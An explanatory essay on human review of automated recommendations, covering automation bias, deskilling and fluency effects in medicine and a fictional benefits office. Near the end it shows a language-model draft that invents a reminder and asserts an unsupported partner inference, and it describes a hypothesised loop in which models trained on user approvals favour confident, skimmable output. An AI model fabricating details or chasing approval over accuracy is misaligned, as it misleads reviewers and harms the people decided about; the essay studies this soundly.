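# Being in the loop and engaging with an automated recommendation

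## What being in the loop means, and what engagement adds

A human in the loop is a person who must act before the output of an automated decision process can take effect. Hospitals, employers, insurers and public agencies use software that proposes a diagnosis, a shortlist, a payment or a refusal, and they have a member of staff approve it. Governments often treat that member of staff as a safeguard. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), drawing on a survey by Ben Green, counts more than forty government policies in the United States that require human oversight of algorithmic decisions or involvement in them. How much protection this gives depends on what the person does before approving, and the approval itself shows very little about that.

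In an invented case, a caseworker in a benefits office handles claims for housing support. For each claim, software reads the file and displays a recommendation to grant or refuse, with two lines of explanation underneath. The caseworker must click "confirm" or "change" before a letter goes to the claimant. A recommendation is any output, whether a score, a label, a ranking or a draft text, that proposes a decision to a person before the decision takes effect. The reviewer is the person who must accept, change or reject it.

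The software recommends refusing a man whose bank records show an income of 1,900 in March, above the limit of 1,600. The recommendation is wrong because 400 of that was a late wage payment for work he did in January, and the scheme's rules count wages in the month the claimant earned them. A payslip on page 11 of the file shows the dates. His March income was 1,500, so he qualifies.

### The steps of a review

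A review that would catch the mistake goes like this:

1. **Read the case.** The caseworker opens the file and reads as far as the payslip, instead of stopping at the two-line explanation.
2. **Form a view.** She works out what she would decide herself: 1,500 is under the limit, so grant.
3. **Compare.** She sets her view beside the recommendation and sees that they differ.
4. **Test the difference against evidence.** Either she has missed something or the software has. She checks the dates on the payslip against the rule on late wages.
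5. **Decide.** She settles on granting the claim and could tell a colleague why.
6. **Have the decision take effect.** She clicks "change", the system accepts the change, and the man gets a letter granting his claim.

The office's log records a claim number, a user name, a time and an outcome, all from the moment the decision takes effect. Suppose the system correctly recommends refusing the next claim. The caseworker might confirm the refusal after reading the file for twenty minutes, or after four seconds without opening it, and the two log entries would differ only in the time stamp. The time stamp is weak evidence of engagement, since the caseworker may have spent a long gap between clicks reading the file or at lunch.

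Each step can also fail while the others go ahead. The caseworker may read every page and never form a view of her own, because the recommendation has already given her one. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) separates this from the question of whether the process needs her at all, since two people in identical positions may differ in whether they reach their judgement independently of the system or through it. The paper's test is whether the person could in principle have formed the same judgement by other means. A surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only through an augmented-reality overlay fails this test. The caseworker passes because everything she needs is in the file, but passing doesn't show that she actually formed her judgement independently. Her screen also shows the recommendation first, so automation bias (the tendency to follow automated output instead of seeking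 and weighing other evidence) can affect her reading from page 1. Some designers reverse the order through cognitive forcing, for example by making the reviewer record a judgement before the recommendation appears.

Later steps can also fail. She may notice the 400 but assume that the software used information she doesn't have. Or she may decide to grant and click "change", but the change stays in a queue because a supervisor never releases it.

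There is some dispute about how much work this takes. *Metis AI* (2026), an essay on tasks that turn on local and relational judgement, argues that for such tasks a reviewer can find out whether a recommendation is appropriate only by making the whole judgement again. That seems right for some claims but too strong for this one, where a single payslip settles the matter. Still, the caseworker has to read the file to learn that the payslip is what she needs to check. A recommendation's verification cost is the time, skill and information she needs to find out whether it is right, and this varies a great deal from claim to claim.

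### In, on and out of the loop

Baum and Laux define a person's position in a decision process by her causal role. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without her contribution. They call this role constitutive and compare it to a gate. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but she can step in to prevent, modify or override them. They call this role corrective and compare it to a switch. When people are out of the loop, or off it, nobody takes part in the individual decision or oversees it. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a company whose software scans CVs and video answers and rejects applicants without anyone reviewing the process.

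If the benefits software were changed slightly, so that the letter went out at five o'clock unless the caseworker objected, she would move from being in the loop to being on it, even with the same screen, files and diligence. An influential scale of automation places these two arrangements at adjacent levels. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux argue that the scale treats a change in kind as just another increment.

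Their definition deliberately leaves out how well the person reviews the decision. A mandatory sign-off puts a person in the loop "however routine" it is. They conclude that someone who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judgement, is not overseeing anything, and that a well-prepared person on the loop may protect people better than a perfunctory person in the loop. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly ranks in-the-loop control as the strongest and slowest form, but warns that it turns into rubber-stamping when throughput is high.

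Other writers classify these roles differently, using some of the same terms. *Metis AI* uses "constitutive" for a person who performs the task with AI as support, and "supervisory" for designs in which a person approves or rejects a finished recommendation. The caseworker's role is therefore constitutive in one usage and supervisory in the other.

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, borrow their scheme from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what machines can compute with and without outside help. They model the person as an oracle that the machine consults, and they ask whether her answer can alter what comes out. A "real query" is a consultation at which different answers lead to different sets of possible outputs. Bringing the machine to a halt with no output doesn't count as a different output. This gives them three arrangements:

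- In trivial monitoring the machine makes no real queries, so the person can only let it proceed or stop it.
- In endpoint action it makes exactly one, at the end, and the person's answer is the output.
- In involved interaction it makes several, and the work passes back and forth.

Their example is a route planner, which may offer the driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or plan the journey with the driver, starting with the choice of destination.

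The caseworker's "change" button makes her click an endpoint action, because her answer settles whether the man gets a grant or a refusal. If she had only a "stop" button, her role would be trivial monitoring, which Chiodo and colleagues classify as on the loop. Baum and Laux would still place her in the loop, since no letter leaves without her. The disagreement is fairly minor because they address different questions: Baum and Laux ask whether the output needs the person, while Chiodo and colleagues ask whether the person can alter its content. Anyone assessing a real office would want both answers. Chiodo and colleagues still regard having only the power to stop a letter as a crucial safety role. They also point out that it is hard to establish which arrangement an office has, because someone must rule out the possibility that the person's answers have no effect on the machine's output.

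Whether a person is in the loop also depends on which task the loop covers. Crootof and colleagues use the example of a lift. If the task is moving the car between floors, lifts lost their human in the loop when the operators went, but if it includes choosing the floor, every passenger is in the loop. The benefits office has the same ambiguity. Suppose the software grants the simplest claims by itself and sends the rest to the caseworker. She is in the loop only for the claims that reach her, and an office that advertises "a human in the loop" may mean just those claims or the whole process.

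Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would rather drop the metaphor. They note that someone kept in the loop by a colleague receives information and normally doesn't have to act on it. In control engineering, a loop carries readings in from sensors and instructions back out to the machinery. A system that decides benefit claims has no such return path, and the phrase makes it easy to assume that a person who sees a decision also controls it. They coin "humanwashing", on the model of "greenwashing", for promotion that exploits this assumption. The phrase is probably too settled in law and business to abandon, and the causal definition removes much of the ambiguity. But Wilson and colleagues are right to ask next what effect the person has and what evidence there is for it.

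### Three ways to define meaningful involvement

One way to define being in the loop is by procedure, so that a person is in the loop if she looked at the recommendation. Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute (2025), in *Humans in the loop*, define the term as a process or design that builds human oversight, intervention and collaboration into a system at strategic points. They then ask what options, data and time the person has, and what liability attaches to her decision. Such questions are attractive because an office can answer them from its own documents before anyone is harmed. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, has issued a similar checklist for human intervention, though it concedes that effectiveness depends heavily on design and practice. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *On the Complexities of Testing for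 Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements*, warn that using checklists is efficient but risks assuming compliance without ensuring that the oversight works.

*Unequal Uncertainty (2025)*, a paper on discrimination by algorithms, describes a reviewer who sees a prediction together with a warning that it is uncertain. She appears to be meaningfully involved, but if she keeps agreeing with the model despite the warnings, her record is equally consistent with rubber-stamping and with the model happening to be right each time. The procedure provides no way to tell which occurred.

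The definition by result is based on how oversight affects decisions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that came from a research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, assesses oversight by whether it makes harms less likely and less severe. It lists three increasingly demanding ways to do this: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and performing better together than either the person or the system does alone.

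Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to find benefit fraud, and for some claimants the process ran from accusation to docked wages with no human involvement. Crootof and colleagues report that 93% of those findings were wrong, compared with 44% where a human reviewer took part. This suggests that the reviewers helped, though the comparison is rough because the cases that reached staff may have differed from those that didn't. We also can't tell from these totals whether the reviewers involved in the wrong findings misjudged the evidence or never weighed it.

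The remaining definition requires the reviewer's acceptance to respond to the reasons for and against the decision, so that the reviewer would probably have rejected the recommendation had it been wrong. The philosophical literature on "meaningful human control" includes a similar condition, known as tracking, which requires a system's behaviour, rather than a reviewer's acceptance, to respond to human reasons. Baum and Laux come close to this definition when they discuss a person who watches and rightly does nothing. They say that her inaction makes no causal difference to that particular output but is not idle, because a defective output "would have been" prevented.

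A hypothetical example shows how the definitions differ. An office uses software to recommend decisions on 1,000 claims, and 50 of the recommendations are wrong. Before it had the software, its staff got 120 out of 1,000 wrong. Two caseworkers, Marsh and Okoro, each review all 1,000 recommendations and open every file. Marsh confirms every recommendation, while Okoro rejects most of the wrong ones and, by mistake, a few of the right ones.

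| | Marsh | Okoro |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts, of 950 right recommendations | 950 | 910 |
| Accepts, of 50 wrong recommendations | 50 | 15 |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 50 | 55 |

Marsh and Okoro are both meaningfully involved if the test is procedure. If the test is results, both improve on the old 120, and Marsh does slightly better than Okoro, although his whole score comes from the software. Compared with the software alone, Marsh makes no difference and Okoro makes the result slightly worse. Only dependence on reasons separates them in the way most people would want when told that "a person checks every claim". Okoro accepts 96% of the right recommendations and 30% of the wrong ones, while Marsh's acceptance has no connection with whether the software is right.

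That connection matters most when something changes. If a software update raises the error rate from 50 to 150 in 1,000, Marsh issues 150 wrong decisions. Okoro issues about 81 if her acceptance rates hold, which they may not, because the new errors could be harder to spot. Nobody could have foreseen this from the quiet month's results. In a benefits office, the results may never show it, because some people who are wrongly refused don't appeal, so nobody learns of the error.

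Engagement is review in which acceptance depends on the merits. The reviewer would probably have rejected the recommendation had it been wrong, and she can say why she accepted it. Rubber-stamping is approval that the reviewer would have given whether or not the recommendation was right. An override is a decision that departs from the recommendation, and it does not by itself show engagement. The definition of engagement includes reasons because a caseworker who overrode every recommendation would reject all the wrong ones, even though her decisions would depend on the merits no more than Marsh's do.

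The definition has drawbacks. Ordinary work doesn't show what a reviewer would have done, so an office has to test for it, for instance by placing seeded errors, which are recommendations known to be wrong, among the real ones. The word "probably" has no natural threshold. Engagement also depends on the kind of mistake, since a caseworker may notice bad arithmetic but miss a misapplied rule. Some experts will find the requirement to say why unfair, because a good clinician can sense that something is off well before she can explain it. The requirement is still worth keeping because somebody else can check a reason that she states. Okoro's 55 against the software's 50 shows that engaged review can leave claimants slightly worse off than no review, so whether an office has engagement is a separate question from whether it should want it.

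### What the person is there for

What being in the loop means depends partly on why the office put a person there. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles for that person and argue that each role needs different powers. They also observe that policymakers rarely say which role they have in mind.

The most familiar reason to keep a person in the loop is to catch errors. These include plain mistakes, biased patterns, and generally sound recommendations that don't fit a particular case. For example, a program's estimate of a treatment's risk may depend on blood transfusions being available, when the physician knows that this patient, a Jehovah's Witness, will refuse one. To catch an error, the person must notice that the result needs changing and be able to change it, and merely being present doesn't ensure either.

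Giving reasons for a decision requires less power over it but more understanding of it. Crootof and colleagues hold that a person can genuinely justify a decision she had no authority to change, provided she has some insight into how the system reached it. Without that insight, her explanation is a rationalisation. It may still persuade the audience, and a person's involvement can make a decision look more legitimate whether or not the reasons given are accurate.

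The case for having a human present is stronger when the aim is to respect the person affected. On the strong version of the argument, a human decision-maker is a mark of respect in itself, and letting a machine decide someone's claim treats him as an object. On the weaker version, which Crootof and colleagues find more palatable, the human matters for what she makes possible, such as hearing the claimant's circumstances or letting him contest the outcome. The man with the late wages would presumably take little comfort from knowing that a person had clicked on his refusal. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) criticises research on oversight for usually focusing on the professional who operates the system and neglecting the person subject to the decision. The criticism applies to engagement too, because a caseworker could review the man's file impeccably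 and never give him a chance to speak.

A person may also be in the loop to bear responsibility. Holding her to account can be legitimate if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. But she can absorb the blame without any of these, and Crootof and colleagues think her "mere powerless presence" may be enough for that. They borrow the term "liability sponge" for someone in that position.

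Slowing a process down is the one respectable purpose that a human can serve almost entirely by being present in the loop. A rule that a human must approve each trade would blunt high-frequency trading even if the human approved every one, because each approval would take time. Presence is also enough to serve two less respectable purposes, preserving someone's job and acting as a token that somebody has done something about the risks of automation. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are currently tokens of this sort. They add that professions with jobs to protect tend to argue for keeping a person on the grounds that people catch errors, which makes it harder to consider requiring better software instead.

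## Why reviewers accept wrong recommendations

The caseworker handling the claim with the late wages can catch the software's mistake, because the payslip is in the file, she knows the rule, and the "change" button works. She may well confirm the refusal anyway. Some of the causes operate within seconds on a single claim, while others build up over months of working with the software. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical diagnosis, traces the study of automation bias back to aviation research. Much of the recent evidence comes from medicine, where an experimenter can compare each recommendation with an established diagnosis.

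### Starting from the software's answer

People's later judgements tend to move towards the first answer they see, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Without a recommendation, the caseworker would have to work out what the man earned in March. With "refuse: income 1,900, limit 1,600" on her screen, she is more likely to check whether 1,900 is right, and the bank records do show 1,900. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that people are more likely to agree with a system's decision when they see it before forming their own.

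The recommendation can also shorten her search. She already has an answer, so she can stop at the first page that fits it instead of reading until she finds one herself. She might stop at the bank records on page 3 and never reach the payslip on page 11. This can happen even if she isn't lazy and doesn't think highly of the software, because the question already looks settled.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured how far a wrong answer can pull specialists. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, and showed a suggested category with each one. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the supposed product some credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were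 wrong. The share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly depended heavily on the suggestion:

| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was correct, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would have seen almost no benefit from experience. Experience helped when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of those mammograms. The middle column shows how the radiologists did with the correct category in front of them, not how they would have done unaided, so the gap between the columns combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones.

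Sánchez objects that 12 errors in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that nothing depended on the readings. These are good reasons not to treat 19.8% as a forecast for a screening clinic. Radiologists in a clinic might follow a given wrong suggestion more or less often than these did, depending on what happens to their attention when errors are rare.

Wrong advice can have the same effect when people think it comes from a human. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, physicians received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell about equally in both cases. A colleague's wrong note might therefore have misled the caseworker too. Unlike a colleague, the software in her office gives a recommendation on every claim.

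### When the system misses something

A reviewer makes an error of commission when she follows a wrong recommendation, and an error of omission when she fails to act because the system didn't prompt her to. Suppose the benefits software also highlighted documents that deserved a closer look but didn't highlight the payslip. The caseworker would be less likely to turn to the payslip on page 11, even though she had seen no false statement about it.

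In an eye-tracking study, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers detected a median of 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they worked with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that they also looked at these cases less often and more briefly. This is fairly direct evidence that they searched less, since readers who searched just as thoroughly but gave too much weight to the absence of a prompt would have shown a normal gaze. The size of the drop is uncertain because the study had only ten readers and the researchers deliberately filled the set of cases with AI errors.

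Errors of omission are also hard to notice afterwards. The Epic Sepsis Model, which alerts hospital staff to patients who may be developing sepsis, was in use at hundreds of American hospitals before anyone evaluated it independently. According to Sánchez, an evaluation covering 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw alerts one patient at a time, so they could not have worked out how many patients the model had missed. A caseworker has the same problem if the software silently grants or closes claims that should have come to her.

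### Training and the Lahore trial

Employers often respond to automation bias by training people to expect it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, provides some evidence on how well this works. It reports a randomized trial, sponsored by the Lahore University of Management Sciences, of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using conventional resources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know which version each participant had received then scored the answers, giving credit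 for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

In the preprint, physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The gap was a little wider for the diagnosis that physicians ranked first, which the first group got right in 90.5% of cases and the second in 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (95% confidence interval 10.0 to 26.6).

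These averages probably understate the effect on physicians who read a wrong recommendation. Half of the cases in the affected group contained no planted error, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The physicians were also free to ignore ChatGPT, so the effect doesn't depend on an employer requiring people to look at the recommendation.

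The trial shows that, for these physicians and these six cases, wrong advice could still do considerable damage after 20 hours of training. It does not show that the course was useless. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, and untrained physicians might have done worse. It also had no group working without ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether the physicians who saw errors did worse than they would have with no advice.

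### Distrusting a recommendation and accepting it anyway

Too much trust in the system may not fully explain why reviewers accept wrong recommendations. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) measured trust and acceptance separately in a pilot study of 68 participants, 59 of them registered nurses and 9 physicians. Each participant read 21 short fictional cases, each with a diagnosis and recommendation written by a language model, and 11 of the 21 were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated it from 1 to 7 for trust, transparency and how likely they were to act on it. They learned whether it was right only after rating it, and gained or lost ten points accordingly.

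After adjustment for other factors, participants rated the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower on average than the right ones, but they still accepted half of the wrong ones (374 of 748). The researchers counted 50 missing responses as rejections; without those, the figure is just under 52%. Participants accepted 84% of the right recommendations (568 of 680), so their acceptance depended only weakly on whether a recommendation was right. They made the right choice 66% of the time, compared with 48% if they had accepted every recommendation.

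This is striking because the participants got feedback after each case, so they could see that the system was wrong about as often as it was right. Choudhury and colleagues warn that the averages don't show that individual nurses recognised an error and accepted it anyway. They suggest that people may accept a recommendation because it looks plausible, saves effort or is hard to verify. Someone who vaguely doubts a diagnosis may have no better one to offer, and may lower her rating without clicking "reject".

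A study of dermatologists seems to support the opposite conclusion. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, showed 223 dermatologists images of 24 skin lesions. The dermatologists rated each lesion on a slider from "definitely benign" to "definitely malignant", then saw the AI's rating beside their own and could change theirs. The researchers told participants that the AI was 80% accurate, and they set it to be wrong on 5 of the 24 lesions.

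The dermatologists barely changed their answers after seeing the AI's advice. Küper and colleagues measured this with the "weight of advice", which is the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance between the advice and her first answer. The average was about 0.1, so a dermatologist who began at 30 and saw a rating of 80 would typically end near 35. Dermatologists who began with a right answer kept it in 487 of 569 cases (86%) when the AI was wrong, but those who began with a wrong answer corrected it in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%) when the AI was right. Overall accuracy rose by one percentage point.

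Choudhury and colleagues suggest that the contrast may come from the participants and the tasks. The dermatologists had 15 years' experience on average and were classifying images in their own field, while the nurses were judging diagnoses from short descriptions. *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021), a pilot study of 50 general practitioners, supports the idea that expertise matters. When a fictitious AI tool misdiagnosed a skin lesion, only 10% of the practitioners disagreed with it, and those with some knowledge of dermatology did better.

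Another difference is that the dermatologists recorded an answer before they saw the advice, while the nurses saw the case and the recommendation on one screen. Recording an answer first gives a person something to compare with the recommendation, and perhaps something to defend. But the order can't be the whole explanation. The general practitioners apparently also gave a diagnosis before they saw the tool's, since the study reports their accuracy before and after, and most of them still failed to reject the wrong advice.

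Part of the contrast also disappears once both studies use the same denominator. The figure of 86% leaves out every case in which the dermatologist was wrong to begin with. Here are all 1,115 cases in which the AI was wrong:

| Dermatologist's first answer | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right (569 cases) | 487 | 82 |
| Wrong (546 cases) | 3 | 543 |

The dermatologists ended with a wrong answer in 625 of these cases, or 56%, which is no better than the nurses' 50%. But they had started with the right answer in only 82 of the 625 and were already wrong in the rest. (Some of those initial answers were closer to indecision, because Küper and colleagues counted ratings near the middle of the scale as wrong.) The nurses never recorded an answer of their own, so we can't say how many of their 374 acceptances the recommendation caused. Some nurses might have reached the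 same wrong diagnosis unaided. The dermatologists were probably less suggestible than the nurses, but the two headline figures exaggerate the difference.

The bottom row of the table shows a different problem: a second opinion gives little protection when it shares the reviewer's mistake. When the dermatologist had got a lesion wrong and the AI was also wrong about it, she ended with the right answer 3 times in 546. This is understandable, since she saw nothing that would make her reconsider.

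Prior beliefs can have a similar effect before the reviewer has looked at the case. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), writing about public administration, use the term selective adherence for following advice when it fits what one already believes. Suppose the caseworker thinks that single men often hide income. She'll find a recommendation to refuse the man with the late wages plausible and confirm it quickly, but if the next recommendation is to grant a single man's claim, she'll search his file for a reason to override it. Her log would show many overrides, so she would appear to be judging independently. But how closely she checked a recommendation would still depend on who the claimant was, and she would check wrong refusals the least.

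### Watching a system that is usually right

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified a more basic difficulty. Designers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the human operator, then ask the operator to monitor whether it is working properly. In the office where Marsh and Okoro work, staff used to get 120 claims in 1,000 wrong. The software gets 50 wrong, and the office now expects the same staff to find those 50.

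The argument is strong, but monitoring can still work. Checking an answer can be much easier than producing one, as with the payslip. People and software also tend to fail on different cases, so a reviewer who makes more mistakes overall may still have knowledge that the software lacks. Bainbridge's point is strongest when the reviewer can check a recommendation only by redoing the whole task, since she would then be checking a better performer's work against her own worse attempt.

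An accurate system also gives its reviewer few errors to find. If one recommendation in 200 is wrong and a proper check takes ten minutes, the caseworker will spend about 33 hours checking for each error she could catch. After a long run of correct recommendations, she has rightly learned that the next one is probably correct too. She may get bored and lose attention, or she may decide that reading the whole file isn't worth the time. Either way, she'll be least attentive when an error does appear.

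The experiments offer only hints about this. In the nurse pilot, trust in one recommendation correlated with trust in the previous one. This could be because people carry an impression of the system from case to case, or because some people simply give higher ratings. Everyone in that study saw four correct recommendations before the first wrong one, which 28 of the 68 participants (41%) accepted. That was below the study's average, so four correct recommendations in a row evidently weren't enough to make people accept anything.

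No participant in these studies had seen a thousand correct answers in a row, because researchers need errors to study and so make them common. The recommendations were wrong 21% of the time for the dermatologists, 30% in the main set for the radiologists, half the time for the Lahore physicians who saw planted errors, and 52% for the nurses. If vigilance does fall as errors become rarer, this partly counters the objection to the mammography experiment, because radiologists in a real clinic would see far fewer wrong suggestions but might follow a larger share of them.

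### Losing the skill that checking needs

A reviewer also needs to stay good enough at the underlying task to recognise a mistake. Mitchell and colleagues summarise Bainbridge's argument that operators lose skill and awareness of the situation as an automated system does more, which leaves them least prepared when they most need to step in.

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They compared colonoscopies performed without the software in the three months before its introduction with those performed without it in the three months after. Sánchez reports that the endoscopists found at least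 one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before and in 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

If AI exposure caused that drop, the effect is large, about a fifth of the adenoma detection rate. But the study was observational, so the patients in the periods before and after may have differed in ways that the researchers' adjustments didn't capture. The observation periods were also short, and seasonal changes or some other trend could have contributed. Sánchez seems right to treat the result as an early signal.

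A larger Norwegian trial did not find the same thing. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The trial measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

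| Endoscopists | Before | With software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its starting rate. The experienced group's odds of finding a polyp were then 0.93 times their starting odds, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That interval is consistent with a modest loss of skill, but the corresponding Polish estimate of 0.69 falls outside the interval. The comparison is loose because the two studies counted different growths and some of the inexperienced Norwegians performed few colonoscopies in the last phase.

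Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish endoscopists were still using the software for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Any loss of skill may therefore fade once the software is gone. That would be reassuring about the doctors' long-term abilities, but much less so for a benefits office, which has no plan to remove its software and needs its caseworkers to spot mistakes while they are using it. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose any skill.

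Mitchell and colleagues apply the worry to AI agents, summing it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". These agents are programs built on language models that carry out a task in many steps, such as editing files or making payments, and ask the user to approve some of the steps. The user has to follow a fast stream of plans and actions, and after enough requests she may approve them without paying close attention. She also does less of the work herself and gets less practice at judging it.

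The slogan goes further than the evidence cited for it. Much of that evidence concerns people who use AI to do their work, such as essay writers and programmers, and only some concerns people who check its output. Extending the evidence to coding agents is reasonable, because the same person often does both. The caseworker, by contrast, practises the skill she needs for checking when she reads each file and works out her own answer. She would lose that practice by confirming recommendations without opening the file, so rubber-stamping would weaken her skill more than oversight would.

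Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as they happen, and that agents are changing too fast for users' habits to catch up. The first point is convincing, but the second is a prediction about learning that the necessary long-term studies haven't yet settled.

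Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that could make the problem worse, though they don't claim to have observed it in a deployed agent. Developers train and evaluate many systems partly on whether users approve of the output. If tired users approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, and developers count those approvals as successes, training will favour that kind of output.

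## Checking how a recommendation reads instead of whether it is right

People approve text because it is confident and easy to skim, even when they aren't tired. Fluency is how easily someone can read and understand a text or display, whatever its accuracy, and people tend to treat it as a sign of truth. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed participants short statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. Participants called a statement true more often when it was easy to read.

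Familiarity is a common explanation for why statements that are easy to read seem true. People take in a statement more easily the second time, and statements that keep turning up are probably true more often than not. Ease is then a reasonable rough guide to truth when it comes from having come across the statement before. But readers can't easily tell where the ease comes from, so they may also find a statement more believable because the type is clear or the sentence is well written.

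When a person wrote the summary, a supervisor can treat clear writing as weak evidence that it is right. A colleague who sets out a claim clearly, with the dates in order and the right rule named, has probably read the file. One who skimmed it is more likely to contradict herself or write vaguely.

A language model produces orderly, grammatical prose whether or not it has the facts right. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint about policing, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that an officer therefore can't review a model's analysis the way they would a colleague's. The quality of a colleague's reasoning is some guide to whether the conclusion is right, but they argue that a model's persuasiveness is unrelated to its reliability, and that its more persuasive analyses may even be less reliable.

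The stronger half of that claim draws on experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) with 19 language models and nearly 77,000 participants. Where training or prompting made the models more persuasive, it also made them less accurate. These models were pushed to persuade, so the result doesn't show that a well-written case summary is more likely to be wrong than a clumsy one. Even the weaker half needs qualifying, because better models probably write better and also make fewer mistakes. But the caseworker reads many drafts from the same system, all about equally polished, so the quality of the prose can't help her find the one that is wrong.

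*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* describes a comparison by Kaur and colleagues in which health professionals rated ten replies to patients written by GPT-3.5 and ten written by doctors. The raters scored the model's replies significantly higher for readability and empathy, but found no significant difference in accuracy or relevance. Twenty replies are too few to rule out a modest difference in accuracy. Still, a reader who judged the replies by readability would have preferred the model's without good grounds for thinking them more accurate.

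### One draft and two readers

Suppose the benefits office starts using a language model to draft a summary of each file, with a recommendation at the end. Marsh and Okoro, the two caseworkers who reviewed the same 1,000 claims, each receive this draft about a woman with a 40-page file:

> Ms Hale rents a two-bedroom flat with her son, aged nine. She is two months behind with the rent. She failed to attend her review on 5 March and did not reply to a reminder sent on 12 March. She receives 150 a month from J. Hale, which indicates that a partner is contributing to the household. Recommendation: suspend support until she provides details of the partner's income.

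The model's draft has three faults. It includes a reminder that the office never sent. It leaves out Ms Hale's inpatient stay from 3 to 10 March, which is shown in a hospital letter on page 31. And nothing in the file supports the inference that J. Hale is her partner.

Marsh changes "failed to attend" to "missed", which sounds less hostile, and joins the summary's first two sentences. He thinks "indicates" is a bit strong, so he replaces it with "suggests". The summary now reads better and is kinder to Ms Hale, but all three faults are still there. The last change may even have made the inference easier to accept, because a hedged sentence looks as if its writer has weighed the evidence. If the office's log records edits, it will show that Marsh worked on the draft.

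Okoro takes each claim and looks for its basis in the file:

| Claim in the draft | What Okoro finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Two-bedroom flat, son aged nine | Application form, page 2 | Supported |
| Two months behind with the rent | Landlord's letter, page 6 | Supported |
| Absent from the review on 5 March | Appointment record, page 9 | Supported |
| No reply to a reminder of 12 March | No reminder in the correspondence | Invented |
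| 150 a month from J. Hale | Bank statement, page 14 | Supported |
| J. Hale is a partner | A name on the statement, nothing more | Unsupported inference |

Okoro catches the invention and the inference. Because half of the inference's sentence is true, a reader who finds the 150 on the statement may accept the whole sentence, even though the statement is equally consistent with a mother or a brother helping out. The invention takes longer to establish. One page is enough to confirm the rent arrears, but she has to read all the correspondence to be confident that there was no reminder.

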